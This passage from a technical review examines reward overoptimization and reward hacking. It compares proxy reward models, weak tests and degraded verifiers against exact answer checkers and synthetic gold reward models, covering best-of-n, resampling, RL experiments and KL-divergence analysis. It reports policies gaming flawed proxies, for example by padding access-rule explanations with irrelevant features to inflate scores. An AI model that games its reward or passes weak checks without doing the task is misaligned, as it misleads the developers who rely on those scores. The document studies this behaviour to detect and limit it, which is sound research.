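Other results in the paper also suggest that the verifier learned the task only superficially. Using a large model to write solutions and a small one to verify them worked much better than the reverse, and Cobbe and colleagues thought the verifier might often be relying on coarse heuristics. When they trained on too few problems, the verifier did not help at all. Gao and colleagues found a similar threshold for their proxies, at about 2,000 comparisons.

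Cobbe and colleagues improved accuracy further by taking a vote among the final answers of the top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best among the top three to five solutions when there were 100 to rank, and among about the top 30 when there were 3,200. Plain best-of-n selects a single wrong solution with an extreme score, but a vote rejects its answer unless other highly ranked solutions reach the same one.

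An informal experiment on MATH came even closer to the synthetic design. A model that was weak at mathematics wrote many solutions to each problem, and the experimenter trained classifiers on about 15,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Each classifier then picked the solution it rated highest out of n for each problem in a separate set of 1,000. As n grew, the share of picks that were correct often rose and then fell.

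This is nearly Gao and colleagues' procedure with a program in place of the gold reward model. The classifiers were trained on gold labels, so the fall must come from imperfect learning. It also cannot be an artifact of using one neural network to grade another. But the experiment was small, with a handful of model combinations, no fitted curves and no policy trained against the classifiers.

*V-STaR* (2024), which used DPO to train a verifier for a 7-billion-parameter model, shows weaker signs of the same problem on GSM8K. With up to 64 candidates, the verifier picked correct solutions far more often than a majority vote did. Its lead began to shrink slightly with more candidates, which the paper compares to the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw. This is at most a hint, because the lead can shrink without the verifier's accuracy falling. A second verifier, trained on the same data to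 predict whether a solution was correct, could not search effectively through more than four candidates.

### Ordinary tests as the proxy, fuller tests as the gold

In programming, a test suite can serve as the proxy too. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few tests. Their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests for the same tasks. A policy writes programs until one passes the ordinary tests, and that program counts as correct only if it also passes the extended tests.

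One HumanEval task is to write a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One program in the study did this but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests, whose lists contained only whole numbers, but failed the fuller ones.

Nothing in this proxy is learned, so all its error comes from the ordinary tests checking less than the task requires. This error would shrink with better tests but not with more training data.

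The result is a ceiling on accuracy. Let q be the probability that one attempt is correct and f the probability that it is wrong but passes the ordinary tests. Suppose correct programs always pass. The attempts are independent, so the first program to pass is correct with probability

q / (q + f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. More attempts make the policy more likely to find a program that passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

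Stroebl and colleagues give values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval that make the size of the effect clear. In their simplified model, 58% of tasks are easy, and one attempt at an easy task is correct 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The ordinary tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. The ceilings are then

easy tasks: 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.13 × 0.25) = 96%

hard tasks: 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25) = 37%

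all tasks: 0.58 × 96% + 0.42 × 37% = 72%.

A single attempt is right 56% of the time, and unlimited resampling raises that by at most 16 points, to 72%. If the tests caught every wrong program, accuracy with resampling would approach 100%.

The researchers collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from models of varying strength. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the fuller tests more often. Many weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, however many times they were resampled. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

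If wrong programs carry no penalty, accuracy climbs toward the ceiling and stays there without falling. Stroebl and colleagues therefore also scored a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss of between 0 and 8, and no passing program as zero. When the loss was 4, the average score peaked at five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

The two kinds of task explain the peak. In the worked example, one failed attempt raises the probability that a task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. On hard tasks, the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the first two attempts each bring a net gain on average, but the third brings a net loss. The position of the peak depends on the penalty the experimenter chose, and it varied a lot between models. For the Code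 Llama and Command families, the share of false passes grew slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small. The researchers could not explain the difference.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have seen none of this if they had used the ordinary tests as both proxy and gold. They assume that a program is correct if it passes the fuller tests. If those tests also miss some errors, the true ceilings are even lower.

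### An exact score for explanations

A checker that looks only at the final answer scores every correct response the same, however poor the reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can also score the reasons. They also trained policies with reinforcement learning, which the best-of-n and resampling studies above did not do.

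The task concerns access rules, which determine whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the authentication level, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. Each feature has a few values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and a program can compute the decision for every one. The policy receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining why the rules allowed or blocked the request. Another program extracts the features that the explanation cites.

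A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if removing any feature breaks this. The program can run through every combination, so it finds all the minimal sufficient sets for a request. It then computes

- precision, the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set;
- recall, the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites, using whichever set matches best.

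The gold score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and its recall was 1, so the harmonic mean was 2 × 0.375 / 1.375 = 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this exact verifier in seven ways, each a shortcut that developers take in practice, and used the degraded versions as proxies. Before any training, they audited most of these proxies on artificial explanations of 60 requests, written so that the cited features were known in advance. Some explanations cited exactly the right features, some cited only half of the right ones, and some cited all ten features. Others stated only the decision, got the decision wrong, or cited only irrelevant features. The audit mainly measured selection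 error, the probability that the proxy gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The error is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for coin flips.

They then trained Qwen3-4B against each proxy for 150 steps. This 4-billion-parameter model had already been fine-tuned on another model's explanations. At each step, the policy wrote eight explanations of one decision, and the update favored those that scored above the group's average. The exact verifier also scored every explanation, but its scores affected training only in the control runs. The final gold scores come from 96 requests under four sets of rules that the policy had not trained on. The starting score was 0.731.

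| Proxy | What it gets wrong | Selection error before training | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier (control) | Nothing | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves precision out of the score | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature as cited or uncited 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
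| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.023 to 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | Relies on a language model to extract the cited features | Not in this audit | 0.865 |

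Two final scores mean two runs with different random seeds. The control runs averaged 0.871, so the exact reward was worth training on.

### Four patterns in training

The sufficiency proxy produced clear overoptimization. In the first run, it scored the final policy at 0.940 on the held-out requests, while the gold score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, because citing nearly every feature always settles the decision and the proxy did not penalize irrelevant ones. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also became slightly shorter, so a developer watching for longer responses would have missed the padding. The recall-only proxy led to the same padding and scored the final policy at 0.974, against a gold score of 0.692.

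Learning nearly stopped with the outcome-only proxy because almost every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks. When all eight explanations in a group have the same score, none is above average and the update is zero. This happened in 137 of the 150 steps, and the gold score drifted down to 0.714. The proxy's score stayed at its maximum throughout, so its curve did not show the decline.

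Random noise weakened the training signal without opening a loophole. With ten features, an error rate of 15% per feature leaves only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of explanations with every feature read correctly. The policy still improved to 0.821 at a 5% error rate, but it ended below its starting point at 15% and 30%. The noisy proxies scored these policies lower than the exact verifier did, so their scores would at least not have misled a developer into thinking training had gone well.

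The remaining proxies did little or no harm. Average scores from the proxies with outdated rules ended more than 0.3 below the gold scores, but the policies still finished at 0.875 and 0.840. Updates depend mostly on how the explanations in a group compare with one another, and a missing rule rarely changed that order. The model judge gave generous scores at first, and the researchers informally expected trouble, but its rankings were good and the policy ended level with the controls. One of the two runs with coarse categories finished 0.065 below the control average, outside the 0.05 margin the researchers had set for calling a proxy harmless.

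The noise results also depend on a stable training method. In an earlier version, with a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of each update, the policy trained with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083. One policy trained on the exact reward also collapsed, to 0.401. Each figure comes from only eight requests, but the drops are too large for the small sample to explain. A falling gold score under reinforcement learning can therefore come from unstable training rather than from the proxy, and a control run trained on the exact reward is the way to tell which.

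### How far the audit predicts the damage

Selection error alone does not explain the table. The outcome-only proxy had the worst error, yet the sufficiency proxy did more harm. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore added two things: whether the proxy's scores are on average too high (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic), and the share u of training steps that produced any update. With s as the selection error, they fitted

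damage ≈ β · s · u,

where damage is the control average minus the final gold score. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic proxies and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204.

Optimistic errors plausibly do more harm because they reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, while pessimistic ones mostly withhold credit for good behavior. But the fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because its selection errors come from a second audit, which the researchers ran after training, on the same rules as the training runs. The formula also predicts only about half the damage from the outcome-only proxy.

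They then repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, in eight configurations that varied the model, its fine-tuning, its numerical precision and other settings. They recorded most of their predictions before the runs. Nine predictions held, six failed and one held only within the noise.

The overall pattern held in the ten new runs. The sufficiency proxy did damage in all ten, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the policies padded their explanations every time. The recall-only proxy did even more damage. Optimistic errors again did more damage than pessimistic ones, 3.2 times as much compared with 2.3 times in the original runs, although the new estimate could be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5.

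The amount of damage did not replicate. The sufficiency proxy caused average damage of 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The fitted coefficients also shrank, to 0.565 and 0.175. Matching the number of trainable parameters did not close the gap, and neither did changing the numerical precision or training for longer. Starting from a better policy did matter in one case, raising the damage with the second model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 0.017 to 0.087. Developers can therefore use this kind of audit to identify dangerous proxies, but not yet to predict how much a given run will lose. No policy in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters, and several of the proxies had only one original run.

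A final test used five real sets of access rules that none of the policies had seen. The policy trained on the sufficiency proxy kept padding its explanations, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of only 0.702. It still had the highest average gold score of any policy, 0.779, against 0.740 and 0.745 for the policies trained on the exact reward, though the differences were within the margin of error. The program had computed every score correctly, but on these rules, explanations that cited almost everything got a high harmonic mean. The researchers saw the padding only when they looked at precision and recall separately.

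## Whether the two designs give curves of the same shape

Exact gold and synthetic gold could give curves of the same shape in three senses. The gold score could rise and then fall under both, the fall could follow Gao and colleagues' formulas under both, or the score could peak at about the same point. A developer who wants to find a safe stopping point with one kind of gold and use it with the other needs the peaks to match. There is good evidence that the score rises and then falls under both, little evidence that both follow the formulas, and almost no evidence that the peaks match.

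### How accuracy can rise and then fall

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, half of a policy's solutions to the problem about Beth's cookies end in the correct answer, 6. One in 1,000 is a decoy, meaning a friendly, well-laid-out solution that ends in 1.5. The proxy scores decoys highest, then correct solutions, then the other wrong ones.

Best-of-n returns a correct solution if the sample contains no decoy and at least one correct solution. The chance of drawing no decoy is 0.999ⁿ. That includes a chance of 0.499ⁿ that every solution is an ordinary wrong one, so

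accuracy = 0.999ⁿ − 0.499ⁿ.

This is 50% at n = 1, peaks at n = 9, and then falls from 98.9% at n = 10 to 90.5% at n = 100 and 36.8% at n = 1,000. Up to the peak, extra samples help by making it more likely that at least one solution is correct. After it, they mostly increase the chance of drawing a decoy.

The proxy in this example does very well on the usual test. Given a random correct solution and a random wrong one, it scores the correct one higher 99.8% of the time, because only one wrong solution in 500 is a decoy. A high score on this test therefore doesn't rule out a steep fall at large n.

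In the limit of large n, best-of-n returns the solution that the proxy scores highest among all those the policy can write. Accuracy on each problem therefore approaches either 0% or 100%, and average accuracy approaches the share of problems whose highest-scoring solution is correct. If half of the problems have no decoy, the average levels off at 50%.

### What an average over problems can hide

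An average can also conceal a turnover completely. Keep the decoy on half of the problems. On the other half, suppose only one solution in 1,000 is correct, but the proxy ranks it first. Accuracy on those problems is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the average over both halves is

½(0.999ⁿ − 0.499ⁿ) + ½(1 − 0.999ⁿ) = ½(1 − 0.499ⁿ).

The terms with 0.999ⁿ cancel. The average climbs from 25% to 50% by about n = 10 and stays there, while accuracy on the problems with a decoy falls from 99% toward zero. Brown and colleagues' nearly flat curve for ArmoRM on MATH could likewise come from gains on some problems offsetting losses on others, or it could come from little change on any problem. Separate curves for each problem would distinguish the two.

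When gold is a reward model's score, a few prompts can outweigh all the rest in the average. Suppose optimization raises the gold score by 0.2 on 95 prompts and lowers it by 4 on the other five. The average falls slightly, although 95% of the responses improved. When gold is accuracy, the score on a problem can fall by at most 1, so the same gains on 95 problems would outweigh even complete failure on the other five. A turnover is therefore more likely with synthetic gold when the damage is rare but severe.

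### Which shapes best-of-n can produce

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove which shapes are possible. They assume no ties and rank all responses by proxy score, with rank u between 0 and 1. The rank of the response that best-of-n selects has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the earlier derivation of KL divergence.

Their theorem covers any selection method with one adjustable setting, such as n, that meets two conditions. First, increasing the setting must shift probability toward higher ranks, meaning that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with the rank u. Second, the derivative of the log density with respect to the setting must be continuous and increase with u. Best-of-n meets both conditions, since its derivative is 1/n + log u. The gold score only has to be bounded and non-negative, which covers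 any answer checker.

The theorem shows that the average gold score either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Its curve therefore has one of four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or steady decline. Two of these end in improvement, so a falling gold score isn't inevitable, even though Khalaf and colleagues title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

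The theorem is also too strong as stated. Suppose the correct solutions to a problem occupy the ranks from 0.5 to 0.99 and those above 0.9999. This gold score is bounded and non-negative, but the best-of-n accuracy curve turns twice, rising from 49% at n = 1 to 93% at n = 6, falling to 6% at n = 500, and rising again to 63% at n = 10,000.

The conclusion does hold if the gold score changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. Increasing n moves the selection steadily up the ranking, so the curve follows the gold score's rises and falls. It can smooth some of them out but can't add new ones. In the example with the decoy, the solutions go from wrong to right to wrong as their rank increases, and the curve has one peak. A curve averaged over many problems depends on the average gold score at each rank, which can change direction more than once even if no single problem's gold score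 does.

The curve's shape depends on how the gold score varies along the proxy's ranking, so with the same proxy, one gold score can rise and then fall while another rises steadily. This argument applies whether the gold score comes from a program or a neural network.

### Turnovers in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments

In their first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt from the Reddit summarization data, and a reward model of the same size served as the proxy. The researchers defined the gold score as equal to the proxy score, except among the top-ranked responses, where it fell as the proxy score rose. Under best-of-n, the gold score rose and then fell as n increased. This confirms that a proxy with errors only at the top of its ranking is enough to produce this rise and fall, but it can't show how common such proxies are.

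The second experiment used the same design as Coste and colleagues. The gold scores came from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs labeled by AlpacaRM, with either no label noise or a quarter of the labels wrong, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. They tested each proxy on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses per prompt. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell. The experiment didn't use an answer checker, so it is evidence of a rise and fall only for synthetic gold.

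Khalaf and colleagues also offer a method for choosing n, called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores. With g(u) as the gold score at rank u, the slope of the best-of-n curve is zero when

∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n·log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n), which best-of-n selects more often as n increases, and negative for lower ranks. At the solution, the gold score gains as much from the higher ranks as it loses from the lower ranks. HedgeTune finds this value of n numerically and rounds it, from 9.43 to 9 in the example with the decoy.

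The same method can tune two gentler ways of selecting a response. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). Setting λ to zero ignores the proxy, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson, which the paper introduces, sets the number of samples for each prompt to one plus a random Poisson variable. In the first experiment, with errors only in the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

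HedgeTune searches for a single point with zero slope, so it can go wrong when the curve turns more than once. In the counterexample above, the slope is zero near the peak at n = 6 and again near the bottom at about n = 460. An experimenter with a pool of scored responses can avoid this problem by using the estimator from *WebGPT* to compute the gold score at every n. If no answer checker can supply the gold scores, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a model judge or a stronger reward model, though the chosen n is then only as reliable as that substitute.

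### Runs with both kinds of gold

Experiments with exact gold have produced curves of several shapes. Accuracy fell beyond 400 samples in Cobbe et al., stayed almost flat in Brown et al., and climbed toward a ceiling in Stroebl et al. when wrong programs carried no penalty. Huang, Block et al. (2025) found that curves turned over with weak proxies but not always with strong ones. Because these studies used different policies, proxies and tasks, they can't isolate the effect of the gold, which can be done by scoring the same responses with both kinds.

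*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a reward model's results on the RewardMATH benchmark predict overoptimization. The benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks one correct solution above nine wrong ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues trained proxies on different amounts of data in a synthetic setup like Gao and colleagues', optimized against them with best-of-n and PPO, and plotted both the gold model's score and the share of problems answered correctly.

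The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that overoptimization appeared in accuracy as well as in the gold model's scores. This is the most direct evidence that the curves from both designs can rise and then fall. If the gold model's scores had fallen only because of a quirk in that model, we would not expect accuracy on the same runs to fall too. The page also reports that proxies trained on less data reached their peak at a lower KL divergence.

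Several of the same researchers returned to the question in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), with thirteen existing reward models as proxies. They drew 1,024 solutions (5.93 nats) to each problem in MATH-500 from each of two policies and used each proxy to select among them. They checked whether each selected solution's answer was correct and also scored the solution with a gold reward model. The gold model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, is a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution instead of only the whole.

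They summarized each proxy with a number γ, which they call the degree of overoptimization. They fitted the best-of-n formula to two curves, f for the gold and g for the proxy, and computed

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of the KL divergence and k its largest value. The published values make most sense if f is the gain from selecting with the gold itself and g the gain from selecting with the proxy. The weakest proxies have a γ close to 1, as they should if selecting with them gains almost nothing.

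On that reading, γ measures how much of the possible improvement a proxy misses and does not require a turnover. A proxy that achieved 40% of the ideal gain at every n, and never declined, would have a γ of 0.6. Results for one policy, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, include these:

| Proxy | γ with the reward model as gold | γ with accuracy as gold | Accuracy with best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.307 | 0.457 | 52.8% |
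| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.510 | 0.598 | 46.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.634 | 0.757 | 37.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.663 | 0.752 | 39.4% |
| ArmoRM | 0.720 | 0.782 | 37.8% |
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.994 | 0.994 | 26.2% |

The 13 proxies rank in almost the same order under both golds, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The results for the other policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, add little because γ with accuracy as gold is about 1.764 times γ with the reward model as gold for 12 of the 13 proxies. Two independent measurements are unlikely to give such a constant ratio.

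The close agreement was also found in a case that favors synthetic gold. Kim and colleagues chose their gold model because it gave the highest best-of-64 accuracy of all the candidates, so they had already used an answer checker to find a reward model that tracks correctness. Even this model had a γ of 0.416 when they used it as a proxy with accuracy as the gold. Open-ended tasks have no answer checker to help choose the gold model.

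### Whether accuracy can follow the formulas

Gao and colleagues say that the b term in their best-of-n formula, d(a − b·d), implies an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it can't follow this formula or the one for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), indefinitely.

How soon the limit matters depends on the peak. Write A for the initial accuracy, G for the largest gain and x for the distance as a multiple of the peak's distance. The best-of-n formula then becomes G(2x − x²), and the predicted accuracy reaches zero at

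x = 1 + √(1 + A/G).

Suppose accuracy starts at 40% and peaks at 60%. Then x is 2.73, which corresponds to about 7.5 times the KL divergence at the peak. If the peak is at n = 10, the predicted accuracy reaches zero at around n = 96,000. If the peak is at n = 100, it reaches zero only after more than a trillion samples. The formula can therefore predict impossible accuracies for very large n and still describe every value of n that anyone tests.

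A reward model's gold scores can't fall forever under best-of-n either, because a policy with a length limit can write only finitely many responses. The curve eventually settles at the average gold score of the responses the proxy scores highest, but it may fall much further than accuracy before then. The curves for the two designs should differ most at high divergence, where accuracy has to flatten out but a reward model's score can keep falling.

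Kim and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to accuracy over the range their experiments covered, and they describe the match with their best-of-n data as strong. But they list no coefficients or fitting errors, and they don't report testing the fit on larger values of n than those used to make it. No one seems to have run a comparable test of the reinforcement learning formula on accuracy. The nearest result is from Rafailov and colleagues, who used a win rate as gold. Like accuracy, a win rate has to stay between 0 and 1. A quadratic in d fitted it about as well as the logarithmic formula did.

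A good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because averaging over problems can produce one without any underlying law. Suppose again that half of the solutions to every problem are correct. Each problem also has a decoy, which makes up one solution in 100 for a third of the problems, one in 1,000 for another third, and one in 10,000 for the rest. Fitting d(a − b·d) by least squares to the average gain at n = 1, 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 gives a = 0.777 and b = 0.334.

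| n | Accuracy, decoys all 1 in 1,000 | Accuracy, decoys of three frequencies | Formula fitted to the three frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 42% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 12% | −1% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | −49% |

Up to n = 1,000, the formula is never off by more than about three points. The rarer decoys start lowering accuracy as the more common ones finish doing so, which spreads the fall over a wide range of n. The formula fails badly beyond the range it was fitted to. Kim and colleagues' experiment stops at about 1,000 samples, which is too few to distinguish a true quadratic from a mixture like this one. Gao and colleagues' extension from 1,000 to 60,000 samples was a stronger test, and the formula for accuracy needs a similar one.

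Fitting the formula can create a turnover that isn't in the data. If no problem has a decoy, accuracy is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which never falls as n grows. A least-squares fit at the same five values of n still peaks at about n = 59, with an impossible accuracy of 105%. An experimenter should look for a turnover in the measured scores rather than rely on the peak of a fitted curve.

Gao and colleagues say that much of their results' value depends on whether the results hold in other settings. They saw visually similar curves when they repeated the experiment in the *WebGPT* setting, but they don't present this as a test of the formulas on exact gold.

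### Where the turnover comes

Whether the two kinds of gold peak at the same point on the same run remains open. Kim and colleagues scored one set of runs with both, but they don't list the divergence at which each curve peaks, and the RewardMATH project page shows its curves only as plots, without peak values. γ doesn't give the location of the peak either, because it reduces a whole curve to one area. Peaks from separate studies can't settle the question, because a different proxy can move the peak on its own.

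Even if the two curves peaked at the same point, they might fall by different amounts afterward. In the problem with one decoy in 1,000, a reward model serving as gold might give correct solutions a score of 1 and ordinary wrong ones 0, but give the decoy 0.9 because friendliness and clear layout also raise its scores. Its average score would peak at n = 13, only a third of a nat beyond the peak in accuracy at n = 9. At n = 1,000 the average score would still be 0.94, while accuracy would have fallen to 37%. A developer who continued past the peak would see almost no damage on the reward model's curve. If the reward model gave the decoy the same score as a correct answer, its curve would never fall.

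The peak is also hard to locate from real data, because accuracy barely changes around it. In this example, accuracy falls by 0.2 points between n = 9 and n = 13. With one marked answer to each of 500 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 99% is about 0.4 points. Reusing a large pool of solutions reduces the noise, but two golds could still appear to peak at different n by chance.

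## Whether true reward depends on KL divergence in the same way

KL divergence compares only the optimized policy with the initial one, so calculating it does not involve the gold. When experimenters score the same runs with a reward model and an answer checker, as Kim and colleagues did, they can plot both curves against the same KL values. Applying a KL value from one experiment to another is harder to justify. For example, a developer might let a mathematics run go to 10 nats because summaries kept improving up to about that point. This works only if both experiments measure KL correctly and the same KL carries the same risk in each.

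### When the best-of-n formula overstates the distance

Most best-of-n curves take their KL divergence from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n instead of measuring it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. It describes how selection changes the rank of the chosen response, treating every rank as a separate response. If the policy writes one response very often, or if many responses have the same score, they are tied across a range of ranks. Selection can't favor one part of that range over another, so the true divergence is lower than the formula gives.

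The gap is largest when the proxy is itself a checker. Suppose half of a policy's solutions to the problem about Beth's cookies end in 6, and best-of-n picks at random among the solutions that pass. It returns a wrong solution only if all n are wrong, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. Correct solutions keep their proportions relative to one another, and so do wrong ones, so the divergence depends only on the accuracy:

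KL = log 2 − h(0.5ⁿ), where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x).

Since h is never negative, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats.

| n | True KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 0.69 | 10.0 |

On a plot that used the formula, accuracy would stay at 100% from about 1.4 nats to 10. The policy has stopped moving over that range, but a reader might conclude that it can move a long way without harm.

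If a fraction p of solutions pass, the ceiling on the divergence is log(1/p). Beirami and colleagues show that a policy that resamples until a response passes has exactly this divergence, however many attempts it takes. In Stroebl and colleagues' simplified model of HumanEval, 90% of programs pass the ordinary tests on easy tasks and 35% pass on hard ones, so unlimited resampling moves the policy by only 0.50 nats on average. An experimenter who doesn't know p can still estimate the divergence. If the first pass comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate.

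The formula remains accurate when the proxy gives nearly every response a different score and no single response is likely. If the most likely response has probability δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000 and δ = one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 nats. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, likewise expect the formula to be almost exact for ordinary text, because there are so many possible responses. The formula fails for prompts with short, predictable answers. For a prompt asking for the capital of France, Beirami and colleagues found it quite inaccurate even at about n = 20.

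An off-the-shelf reward model that ranks long mathematical solutions should meet these conditions even though the gold is a checker, so the formula's accuracy depends on the proxy and the responses, not on the gold. Beirami and colleagues also offer a better estimator, based on the probability of the selected response, but it assumes that no two responses have the same score. A checker used as the proxy violates this assumption, and if each correct solution is very unlikely on its own, the estimator gives nearly the same wrong answer as the formula. The experimenter then has to use the total probability of all passing solutions.

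### Distance that has nothing to do with correctness

With exact gold, it is possible to calculate how much divergence a change in accuracy requires. If optimization changes the share of correct solutions to a problem from p to a, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL = [a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p))] + [a·K₁ + (1 − a)·K₀].

K₁ measures how much the distribution over correct solutions changes, and K₀ does the same for wrong ones. The first bracket is the minimum divergence needed for the change in accuracy. Going from 40% to 60% requires 0.08 nats, and going from 40% to 100% requires 0.92. The second bracket contains the rest of the divergence, which comes from changes in wording, layout and length that don't affect the checker's verdict.

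These changes can produce a lot of divergence. A policy that switches to writing only solutions as long as the longest 5% of its earlier ones moves by log 20 = 3.0 nats, about as far as best-of-50, even if its accuracy stays the same. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) gives a measured example from reinforcement learning with a program's verdict as the reward, on a task about increasing sequences of numbers. One policy earned reward for correct answers and another for correct answers in the required format. The first soon wrote much shorter responses, while the second kept roughly its original length and put Python code in nearly every response, up from 35.1%. The increase in code alone requires at least log(1/0.351) = 1.05 nats, yet the two policies reached similar accuracy.

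Length can also change when accuracy cannot improve. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lengthened a model's responses to problems it already solved every time. Factors other than the reward can cause such changes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) traces part of the change to the training loss, since methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which compares several responses to the same prompt) are biased toward certain lengths. The training data matter too. With the same image-and-text model and algorithm, responses became much shorter on one dataset and grew longer when the researchers added a second.

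A fixed limit in nats is hard to carry over to long responses, because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats for a 200-token summary and 50 nats for a 5,000-token chain of reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured token-level changes after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. At over 80% of positions in many cases, and over 98% in some, the trained and initial models gave almost the same probabilities, even without a KL penalty. But if just 2% of 5,000 tokens shift by half a nat each, the total is still 50 nats. The paper measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed log 2 at any token and can't be added up into a KL divergence, so its result can't be used to calculate how many nats a long response moves.

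Length can also lower accuracy by itself. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared policies trained to write at different lengths and found that accuracy did not steadily rise or fall with length. Among the longest outputs, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual samples varied more and were wrong more often. A fall in accuracy at high divergence may therefore come from overlong reasoning rather than errors in the proxy.

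Synthetic gold has a similar problem, because a reward model may score longer responses higher or lower. A change in the policy that leaves accuracy the same can then raise or lower the gold score. Estimates of KL divergence can also miss such a change. In experiments on dialogue, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that response length differed greatly between policies and that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences.

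### Extreme errors at almost no distance

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine whether keeping KL divergence small protects the gold score. They write the proxy score as the gold score plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, meaning that

exp(s·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every s > 0.

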